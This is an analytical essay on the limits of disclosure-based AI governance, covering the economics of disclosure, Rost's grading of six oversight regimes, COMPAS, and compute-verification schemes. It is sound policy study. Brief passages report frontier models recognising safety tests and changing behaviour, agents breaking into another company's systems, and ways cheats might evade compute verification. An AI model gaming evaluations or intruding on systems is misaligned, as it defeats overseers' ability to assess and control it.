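# The limits of disclosure-based AI governance

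## How disclosure is supposed to govern AI developers

Disclosure-based governance is regulation that works mainly by making AI developers publish or report information, instead of licensing or forbidding what they do. A developer might have to publish its plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models, summarise its training data, hand over test results, or tell an agency when something has gone wrong. Most rules that now bind AI developers are of this kind. The method is much older than AI. American legislators applied it to food and drugs in 1906, company accounts in 1934, consumer loans in 1968 and toxic chemicals in 1986, according to Dranove and Jin's review of the economics of disclosure, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010).

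Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. California law defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies that build them publish two kinds of documents. A safety framework describes how the company will find and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons, and often specifies the level of ability at which the company will add safeguards. A system card describes a particular model's abilities and limits, and the safety tests the company ran on it. Both began as voluntary documents, but laws such as California's SB 53 now require parts of them.

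Licensing, liability and bans are blunter tools than disclosure. Under licensing, an agency decides who may sell, usually by looking at inputs such as training and staffing. Liability applies after the fact, when courts make a company pay the people it harmed, and it depends on those people being able to trace the harm and prove it. A ban takes the activity off the market. Disclosure leaves both the product and its maker on the market. Dranove and Jin stress that it has no direct effect on who enters a market, though it can have an indirect effect because informed customers may leave a bad seller. These categories can overlap. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a reporting duty can become so expensive that it operates as a licence or a ban, because few companies can afford to comply. Disclosure can also lead to stricter rules. The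 United States ordered disclosure of cars' rollover risk in 2000 and legislated for minimum rollover standards five years later.

A developer can report to the public, to a regulator, or to an outside reviewer, whom it does not employ and who checks its claims with whatever access it gives. Publication reaches the most readers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), who advised California's governor on frontier models, often prefer it in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harm first and governments have few people to spare. But competitors and attackers can read whatever is published too. A filing with a regulator can include trade secrets and details of weaknesses, provided the agency keeps its files secure and employs someone who can understand them. (Guha and colleagues call this registration and use "disclosure"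 only for publication.) Outside review is a compromise. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe audits as a way to get independent scrutiny without making proprietary technology public. Everyone else then has to trust the reviewer, and so needs to know who paid for the work, how much access the developer gave and what the reviewer was free to publish.

### Five links and four strains

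Whoever the recipient is, a reporting rule changes what a developer does only if five things happen.

1. Knowledge: the developer knows the fact that matters.
2. Reporting: it reports that fact truthfully.
3. Checking: somebody outside the company can test the report against evidence.
4. Use: somebody can understand the report and has the power to act on it.
5. Response: the developer changes its conduct, either because of what those people do or because it expects them to do it.

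If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice, the links depend on one another, which can make the chain more reliable, since a developer that expects a competent check will report more carefully.

Disclosure rules exist because developers know things about their systems that overseers and the public do not. This information asymmetry also weakens reporting, because outsiders cannot easily tell what a report leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the risk with examples from the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections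 speculative. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

Unlike the companies in those cases, AI developers often don't know what they would need to disclose. Guidance for US federal agencies calls on developers to outline a project's potential impacts or risks, but Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee which impacts will occur, how likely they are or how bad they will be. Researchers also disagree about how to explain why a model produced a particular output. An honest report can therefore be wrong or uninformative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that this is a reason to bring in outside evaluators, both to discover new information and to check existing claims, because thousands of people with different backgrounds will find faults that an in-house team misses.

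The difficulty in checking disclosures is verification, which means testing a developer's statement against evidence the developer does not control. Guha and colleagues use American food labels, an apparent success of transparency, as a warning. Congress's audit office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry, and both responsible agencies gave up random sampling.

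Checking and using disclosures also depend on enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, skill, legal power and money a regulator has to detect and punish breaches. The US government's attempt to list its own uses of AI gives some idea of the work involved, even with no profits at stake. A 2020 executive order directed agencies to publish inventories of their uses. At most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and the border agency left out its facial scanning, which it declined to class as AI. An earlier inventory by a Stanford team had taken about 30 students more than a year.

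Incentives affect both whether developers disclose problems and how they respond to them. Disclosure can delay a launch, drive away a customer or lead to a lawsuit. Once a problem is disclosed, someone has to attach financial consequences to it, and Tomei and colleagues look to insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence for that. They give the example of rising premiums that led owners of commercial property in disaster-prone areas to fit new roofs. Something similar could happen with AI when the harm falls on a paying customer. The mechanism is much weaker when the harm falls on third parties, because buyers and investors are guided by their own returns, which leave out other people's losses unless someone adds them in.

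### The unravelling argument

Economists have a reason to think much of this machinery is unnecessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, make essentially the same argument. Firms with good news will report it, so customers can infer bad news from silence. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. A buyer who sees a box marked "at least six apples" can conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same reasoning, an unmarked box is presumably empty.

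Suppose three developers, A, B and C, sell models that would be worth $90, $60 and $30 per user to a hospital that knew how safe each one was. If none of them discloses anything, the hospital cannot tell the models apart and pays the average, $60. A can get $90 by publishing its test results, so it does. The hospital now knows that a silent developer must be B or C, and offers $45. B then publishes and gets $60. C gets $30 whether or not it publishes, because its silence identifies it. Through this unravelling, the hospital learns how safe each model is without anyone requiring disclosure.

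Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a law compelling it is unnecessary. Such a law may even do harm, since sellers who fear lawsuits will bury important facts under trivial ones. But this result holds only under strict conditions, few of which AI clearly meets.

For disclosure to work, claims have to be easy to check. In another of Grossman's examples, anyone can weigh a diamond, but no third party can establish that a product will make the buyer happy. A benchmark score is like the diamond's weight if outsiders can run the model. A developer's statement that it found no sign of dangerous behaviour is closer to the claim about happiness, and outsiders can't run the model at all if the company uses it only in-house. For qualities that buyers can't verify, Grossman proposed a full warranty against some visible failure, which makes the hidden quality irrelevant to the buyer.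 Tomei and colleagues note that AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep sales up. But no company could fully compensate for a catastrophe, so these promises are worth least for the most serious risks.

Grossman also warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. A developer can post a document at little expense, but revealing an unrepaired weakness or a training method that rivals lack is costly.

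The condition least likely to hold for AI is that sceptical readers know the firm has the information. In Milgrom's basic model, buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," but outsiders rarely know which tests an AI developer ran. Suppose the hospital faces a developer that is equally likely to be of A's, B's or C's quality, and thinks there is an even chance that it never ran the tests. Developers with good or middling results still publish, but a silent developer may now have no results to report. Of every four silent developers, three never tested (worth $60 on average) and one tested and got C's result (worth $30), so the hospital pays 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = $52.50. C therefore earns $22.50 more per user by staying silent than by publishing its result.

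Real readers are even more trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which people played a simple disclosure game. Senders reported favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Severe AI accidents are hopefully too rare to give readers that feedback.

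Limited attention causes a separate problem. Milgrom also modelled a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports just the most favourable ones. The buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but never learns what they are. A system card covering 20 tests out of 200 would leave its readers in the same position. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that sellers may not disclose even when disclosure is free, if products have several attributes and customers want different things, which fairly describes the market for general-purpose models.

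Dranove and Jin reviewed evidence, particularly from health care, education and finance, and found that unravelling often does not occur in practice. The same seems true of AI. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they made public, and the average scores were 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for risk mitigation and 15 percent for the effects of models in use. If customers had taken those gaps as a sign of bad news, developers would have hurried to fill them. Grossman did accept that a legal duty to disclose appears useful when buyers don't know what to ask, and a general-purpose model is about as clear a case of that as one could find.

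### When concealment pays

Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers cannot lie. A legislator has to make lying unattractive, and the usual starting point is a simple inequality. A breach pays when

G > p × F

where G is what the developer gains by it, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty.

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds shortly before launch that its model fails a safety test. Reporting the failure would delay the launch and cost $50 million. If the developer conceals it, the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, and the fine is $20 million. The expected penalty is $2 million, so concealment is much cheaper than reporting. Doubling the number of inspectors, and with it the chance of detection, would raise the expected penalty to only $4 million. Even certain detection would not deter concealment, because the fine is smaller than the cost of reporting. With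 a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter concealment.

Exposure can bring losses beyond the fine. Suppose it would also lose the developer contracts worth $300 million. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected loss is $32 million, and concealment is still more profitable than disclosure. At one in five, the expected loss rises to $64 million, and disclosure becomes more profitable. Extra inspectors can therefore change the developer's decision when the penalty is large, even if they would not when it is small, and a large penalty may come from customers rather than the law. The inequality leaves out executives' consciences and concern for their careers.

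Employees can make detection more likely at little public expense if the law protects them. Bommasani and colleagues observe that many existing whistleblower protections focus on violations of law. An engineer who reports that the company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may have no protection, because breaking a company policy is not necessarily illegal.

Evidence from finance also suggests that disclosure works better with enforcement, though expert readers may partly substitute for it. Guha and colleagues cite a study of international accounting standards in which the benefits of mandatory reporting were concentrated in places that stepped up enforcement at the same time. In another study they cite, hedge fund disclosure brought benefits without regulatory enforcement in a market where customers were sophisticated.

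### The argument over disclosure

The California report contains the fullest case for disclosure as a way to govern frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding AI safety bill, and it came out in June 2025. It starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to do anything. Reporting duties ease the dilemma because they produce the missing evidence without committing anyone to a theory of which risks are real. A government that knows what developers do can write better rules, buy AI systems more carefully, and send its few inspectors where the problems are.

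On this view, disclosure places little burden on companies, which already produce much of the information for their own use. They have revealed so little so far that they could reveal much more without sacrificing any security, privacy or trade secrets worth protecting. Incident reports require no work until there is an incident. The group also expects competition to help, since a firm with visibly weaker safety practices would attract scrutiny and its rivals would gain by comparison.

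Withholding evidence of harm can be expensive even for the companies that do it. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the first US regulation, in 1966, required only one cautiously worded warning on each packet. Tobacco companies released their internal evidence only under litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the next 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues take this history as a reason to require disclosure early, before companies have a long record of denial to defend.

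They call transparency "often insufficient" without separate means of verification, and their slogan is "trust but verify". They also acknowledge that transparency can be expensive, citing an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger.

Guha and colleagues think the apparent ease of disclosure rules is a large part of the trouble. Such rules are easy to pass because an agency that knows little about AI can still order companies to reveal whatever is "material", and lawmakers who could never agree to ban police facial recognition can agree to make the police disclose that they use it. But to make the rules work, an agency has to know what to ask for, and then verify the answers with the inspections and penalties that disclosure was supposed to avoid.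 Securities law, the usual example of success, relies on shareholders who can afford to sue, analysts who use filings to value shares, and investors who can sell the same day. AI rules mostly lack this support.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider take the general objection to disclosure furthest in a 2014 book subtitled *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. Guha and colleagues draw on their work to argue that effective disclosure may be neither cheap nor easy, and that it requires people to be able to understand the information, act on it and verify it. Californians ignore cancer warnings because they are everywhere, and Europeans ignore cookie notices for the same reason. Disclosure can also backfire. In several experiments, advisers who had declared a conflict of interest felt free to give more biased advice, and their clients found it harder to refuse because refusing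 now looked like an accusation.

Some of these objections apply less to frontier models. Warning fatigue affects ordinary consumers, but the main readers of a safety framework are regulators, researchers, journalists and perhaps insurers, who have the time and some of the training to assess it. Their main difficulty is verifying what developers disclose. The two camps hold similar views on this point and share some members, since six of the eleven people who wrote the sceptical essay, including Bommasani, later worked on the California report. Even the essay favours reporting of harmful incidents, to remedy ignorance about what AI systems actually do. It remains unclear who should verify the disclosures. When Guha and colleagues wrote, they could find no American agency with the position or resources to audit AI systems, and they considered the independence of private auditors notoriously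 hard to secure.

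## Six tests applied to six existing regimes

Outsiders may be unable to check a developer's report because the law gives them no access, or because the system is too complicated for them to understand even with access. These obstacles have different remedies, and in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) tries to work out which one existing rules face. Rost, who runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, asks the same six questions about six arrangements, ranging from a risk score that American judges see at sentencing to the promises AI companies have made about their most capable models. The paper ranks the arrangements by capability asymmetry, the gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can evaluate. Rost thinks disclosure can cure the secrecy when this gap is small but stops working when it is large.

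### The tests and the scale

Rost treats each test as a necessary condition of legitimate authority, so a regime that fails only one still has a specific defect.

1. Legitimacy, from John Rawls's political philosophy: does the regime justify its decisions with reasons that the people bound by them could reasonably accept?
2. Accountability, from the political scientist Mark Bovens: can an independent body learn what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences?
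3. Corrigibility, from AI safety research by Nate Soares and colleagues: can someone outside correct, restrict or shut down the system?
4. Non-domination, from the philosopher Philip Pettit: can the people affected by a decision challenge it and get it overturned?
5. Subsidiarity, from theorists of multi-level government such as Andreas Follesdal: does each power sit at the lowest level that can use it effectively?
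6. Institutional resilience, from Elinor Ostrom's and James Scott's studies of how institutions last or fail: if one part breaks, do the others keep working?

Corrigibility is the only test without roots in political theory. Soares and colleagues used the word for an AI system that cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off, even if it has incentives to resist. Rost extends the term to the institutions around the system. Non-domination is stricter than it may look, because on Pettit's definition a ruler who never abuses power still dominates people if they cannot prevent abuse. An AI company could release only safe models for years and still fail this test.

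Each regime gets one of four grades on each test. It is strong if working institutions meet the requirement, and adequate if they meet it with minor gaps. It is strained if they meet it only in part and could not close the gaps without reform, and failing if the core requirement goes unmet and no mechanism exists to meet it. Rost also lists specific signs of each grade for each test. One sign of strained accountability is that the overseer depends on self-reporting, so a law that requires companies to report but gives nobody the means to check their reports starts with a poor grade.

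### A worked example: COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, now called equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating when ruling out probation and sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement.

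Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the company calculated it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but restricted how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

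The warnings are a form of disclosure, but a judge mostly learns from them what nobody in the courtroom knows. Even the two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. It is also hard to say what the warnings would have changed for Loomis, since the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score.

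Rost grades sentencing scores as strained on legitimacy because courts have to trust a method that any trained statistician could assess if the company allowed it. Accountability is also strained, because trade secrecy blocks information and there is no system for investigating errors. Corrigibility is adequate because the Wisconsin court restricted COMPAS and other jurisdictions have modified or withdrawn such tools. Subsidiarity and resilience are adequate because each state decides for itself and several rival tools are in use, so one bad tool cannot distort sentencing nationwide.

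The remaining grade, strained on non-domination, is probably justified because Loomis could not find out how much each answer in his report counted toward his score. But the grade also rests partly on the claim that defendants cannot contest what goes into the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin found otherwise. The report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him, and he had the chance to check them.

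COMPAS ranks lowest for capability largely because of one experiment. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a simple formula using two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS with its 137. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Publishing COMPAS's formula would have settled how many of them the score uses.

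*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment. Each of 400 online participants read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years, and learned the answer after every guess. On average, participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated the test, but people did worse relative to the risk tools under other conditions. In predicting violent crime, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, while people were right 83 percent of the time with feedback and 60 percent without it. (Only 11 percent of these defendants were rearrested for violence, so predicting that nobody would be is also right 89 percent of the time.) In a test with another risk tool and fuller case descriptions, the half of defendants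 whom participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who reoffended, while the half the tool rated riskiest included 74 percent.

Judges rarely get instant feedback, so the gap between a risk tool and an unaided judge is probably wider than Rost assumes. That doesn't change the ranking much, because a statistician could still check COMPAS.

Journalists were able to check much of COMPAS without its formula. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrests. It had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

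| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not rearrested who had a medium or high score | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Share of those rearrested who had a low score | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The first two rows became the main evidence that COMPAS was biased, a conclusion Northpointe disputed. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the dataset raised its overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also affects the third row but makes little difference to the first two.

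A tool can have unequal error rates for two groups even when it is equally reliable for both by other measures. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 500 reoffend in one and 400 in the other. The tool flags 70 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the group with 500 reoffenders, it flags 350 of them and 233 people who don't reoffend, or 47 percent of the non-reoffenders. In the other group, it flags 280 reoffenders and 187 people who don't reoffend, or 31 percent of the non-reoffenders. Rost expects forced disclosure to handle most of the legitimacy problem with sentencing scores. Disclosure would certainly let experts test the formula, but courts would still have to decide which kind of equality they owe defendants.

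### The 36 ratings

Rost's full table runs from the smallest capability gap to the largest.

| Regime | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing scores in US states | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical devices with AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
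| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear safeguards | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Medical devices do best among the AI regimes because the regulator can refuse or recall a product. The EU has considerable legal powers, but many member states were late to appoint anyone to use them. The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models only when companies let it. In the bottom row, the companies write the commitments and judge their own compliance. Rost includes nuclear safeguards as a model often proposed for AI, so he leaves them out when looking for a trend. Among the other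 five, sentencing has three strained or failing grades, medical devices one, the EU three, the UK institute four and the companies six.

Rost also compares the columns and finds that legitimacy and non-domination suffer more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. Rost suggests this is because people have to understand a decision before they can accept the reasons for it or contest it, whereas a regulator can shut down a system without knowing how it works. Accountability needs both understanding and power, which might explain why its grades vary most.

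The explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six rows and legitimacy in four, compared with three each for accountability, corrigibility and resilience. Rost considers the EU's resilience grade borderline, and if it dropped to strained, resilience would tie with legitimacy.

### Six forms of opacity

Opacity is whatever stops an overseer from knowing how a system or its developer behaves. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in algorithms, which arise from deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical skill, and the workings of machine learning at scale. She argued that different kinds need different remedies. Rost adapts the idea to regulation and proposes six forms.

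COMPAS illustrates proprietary opacity, where a company withholds information that overseers could understand. Disclosure or access for auditors removes it. Complexity opacity arises when there is too much to review. The US medical regulator can assess any single AI device, but it has authorised more than 1,250 of them and its workforce has shrunk. Setting priorities helps, but anything outside them goes unreviewed. Regulatory opacity hides how a law is put into practice. The EU AI Act requires qualities such as fairness and human oversight, but leaves unelected standards bodies to turn them into technical specifications. The public can understand an AI system and still be unable to see how engineers settled a political question. Opening up the standards process would partly address this.

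Epistemic opacity means that nobody can reliably measure what they want to regulate. Rost's example is that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements nuclear inspectors make.

Adversarial opacity comes from the system itself. A frontier model may recognise a safety test and change its behaviour, so an evaluator who has all the developer's files could still be wrong about how the model will act in use. Self-referential opacity exists where a company sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results. Publication then adds little, because no outside body has the authority to judge what the company publishes.

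Rost draws a boundary before the last two forms. Disclosure works while the overseen party stays passive, and stops working once that party adapts to disclosure or controls how others interpret it. The paper is inconsistent about epistemic opacity. The text places it among the forms where disclosure can help, but the summary table lists disclosure as insufficient, on the grounds that no reform would make AI capabilities countable.

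A bigger difficulty is that "the overseen party" sometimes means a model and sometimes a company. Companies adapted to disclosure rules long before AI, for instance by reporting selectively, and Northpointe could have done the same however simple its product was. A model that changes its behaviour under test is new, and no reporting duty on its developer would remove the problem.

Self-referential opacity, by contrast, has an ordinary remedy, which is to give an outside body the power to set standards and check results. Nor does this opacity require capable AI. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 methods for predicting reoffending in the United States, which found that only one or two studies had tested whether most of them worked, and that the methods' developers had often conducted those studies. Courts could still restrict the tools, so the self-regulation was incomplete, but the example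 suggests that this form of opacity depends more on who checks the system than on how capable it is.

### When independent checks fail together

The theory behind the boundary comes from a companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026). It argues that theories of government assume, without stating it, "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rawls expects citizens to be able to follow the reasons for a policy, and Pettit expects them to recognise when someone has interfered with them arbitrarily. Neither explains what should happen if citizens can't.

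The paper distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. COMPAS is opaque because a company hides the formula, and a court with the power to demand the formula could end the secrecy. A system's reasoning is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with full access. Better tools for examining AI models may reduce opacity, but they would not help with reasoning that no person can follow.

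Oversight can survive a large gap in expertise, as it does with central banks. A bank may explain its decisions badly, but its governor still has to testify before legislators, who can see whether inflation is on target and have economists to advise them. Politicians can also replace the governor. A weakness in one check therefore need not weaken the others. Rost argues that the checks stop being independent when overseers can no longer judge performance for themselves, because they then cannot assess the explanation, question the testimony or know when a sanction is due.

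Losing that independence can make checks much more likely to miss a serious problem. If three independent checks each miss it 20 percent of the time, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three depend on the same judgement and fail on the same occasions, they miss it 20 percent of the time, the same as a single check.

Rost made this argument about a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited role in government. The April paper applies it in reverse, to people overseeing AI. Whether it carries over depends on how closely overseers need to match what they oversee, and often they don't need to. Mathematicians can check proofs they could never have found. People also rely on experts whose work they cannot check at all. Rost replies that this is reasonable because human experts scrutinise one another and build track records, whereas a frontier model has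 no comparable community of peers and much of its record comes from tests it may learn to recognise. Rival AI systems might fill part of that gap, a possibility Rost leaves to future research.

Critics could also call the argument circular, because its tests come from democratic theory, which values decisions that people can understand, while superintelligence is defined as beyond human understanding. Rost answers that existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission get mixed results, so the tests are not designed to fail every institution. This is a fair defence of the tests, but the verdict on superintelligence may still follow mainly from how the paper defines it. The paper's warning about checks that share a hidden dependence is more useful than that verdict.

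### Counting centrifuges and counting chips

Proposals for an international AI regulator often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Its inspectors count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and look for traces of fissile material, and they needn't be as capable as the people they inspect. Rost rates nuclear safeguards strong on accountability for this reason, and argues that AI capabilities offer nothing similar to count. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because another evaluator might be able to elicit it.

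The International Atomic Energy Agency has had little power to act even when its measurements were good. A country can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The agency's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations. An AI agency modelled on it would have the same weakness, as well as the problem of measurement.

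But frontier AI also depends on physical equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt the nuclear agency's own framework to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. (Rost cites their paper, but only on nuclear inspection.) Companies or governments would declare their large computing clusters and what they used them for. An inspector would then have to establish four things:

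- the declared work took place as described;
- that work complied with the rules;
- known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no large data centres remained hidden.

A cheat needs to get round only one of these, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record data such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

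The sensor-based method compares the work a developer declares with how much its chips were used. Suppose a cluster of 40,000 chips runs for 100 days, or 4 million chip-days. Power readings suggest that the chips were busy for 3.8 million of them. The developer declares 2 million chip-days for training a model and 0.8 million for serving customers, and inspectors rerun samples of this work to confirm that it happened. That leaves 1 million chip-days unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the declared training comes to about 6.9 × 10^25 operations, below California's 10^26 threshold for frontier models. The unexplained chip-days amount to another 3.5 × 10^25. If the developer used them to train the same model, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 and the law applies.

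Much of the equipment for this does not exist yet, or nobody has tested it against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. One advantage of the technical methods for companies is that an inspector could test a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would want most.

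Rost is right that capabilities cannot be counted like centrifuges, but counting computation could still expose a secret training run or show that a developer had tested one model and released another. Being able to check for both would make developers' reports more trustworthy.

The count would not show what the model can do. Inspectors would still rely on evaluations for that, which Baker and colleagues describe as limited and treat as a separate problem. The count would also miss small-scale use, even though a frontier model might be dangerous without wide deployment. In the example above, an error of 5 percent in the power readings could hide 190,000 chip-days, the work of 1,900 chips for the whole period. Thresholds become outdated because better chips and algorithms get more capability out of the same budget. And a developer might obey a limit on training operations but still produce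 a model that does what legislators wanted to prevent, such as helping to build weapons.

### How far to trust the ratings

Rost alone assigned all 36 grades and calls for independent raters to repeat the exercise. The paper makes this fairly easy by giving the evidence for each grade and identifying three as borderline. These are the EU's grades for subsidiarity and resilience, and the companies' grade for subsidiarity, a test that may not apply to private promises. If both EU grades fell from adequate to strained, the EU would have five poor grades, more than the UK institute's four, although it ranks lower for capability.

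Other grades look uncertain too. Rost concedes that another analyst might rate medical devices only adequate on accountability, because after approval the regulator relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports. The corrigibility grades are harder to defend. The UK institute fails because it can't compel companies to change or withhold a model. The companies' commitments are rated strained because companies can correct themselves, even though Rost's question is about correction from outside. Both regimes depend on the goodwill of the same companies, so the difference in grades seems hard to justify.

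The main problem, which more raters would not solve, is that the weakest institutions in the sample oversee the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that the table therefore cannot show whether weak oversight or system capability explains the poor grades. Ranking the regimes by age would fit the grades about as well, since the American medical regulator dates from 1906 and the companies' commitments from 2023. Without the commitments, the counts of poor grades are three, one, three and four, which Rost accepts is hardly a trend. The EU's position is also debatable because its law covers everything from spam filters to frontier models. Separating the two causes would require a frontier model overseen by a regulator as powerful as the medical one, and the sample has no such case.

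Rost sets out what would count against each pattern. The claim about opacity would be wrong if a regime for highly capable AI suffered from ordinary trade secrecy that disclosure could fix, or if a simple system showed adversarial or self-referential opacity. The claim about the tests would be wrong if accountability and corrigibility stayed strong despite a large capability gap, or if legitimacy and non-domination failed first where the gap was small.

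These conditions are less clear than they sound. In the sentencing row, where the gap is smallest, legitimacy and non-domination are already strained while corrigibility and resilience are adequate. Rost can reply that strained is not failing, but the row is still close to the result that is supposed to refute the theory. Elsewhere in the paper, Rost predicts that a powerful climate model or protein-folding system would remain governable through disclosure because it does not adapt to oversight. If its owner kept such a system secret, it would seem to be the counterexample that refutes the claim about opacity. The prediction makes more sense if what matters is whether a system adapts rather than how capable it is.

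The paper also predates July 2026, when a developer's AI agents broke into another company's systems, so its grades for frontier AI reflect the situation in spring 2026. If Rost is right, compulsory disclosure should work well at the other end of the scale, for simple software whose makers merely prefer to keep it secret, and that claim can be tested without a frontier model.

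## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Hiring software is a good test of that claim. Many employers use programs that score or rank job applicants, and anyone who knows who applied and who advanced can check the results for bias with a calculator. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to publish the results of such a check. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023.

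An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and post a summary of the latest audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city doesn't approve auditors, so employers choose their own.

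An employer can keep using a tool that does badly in the audit. DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no action on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one. The law relies on publicity instead. Applicants are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers are supposed to respond by choosing fairer ones.

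### The impact ratio

The audits report an impact ratio for each group of candidates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

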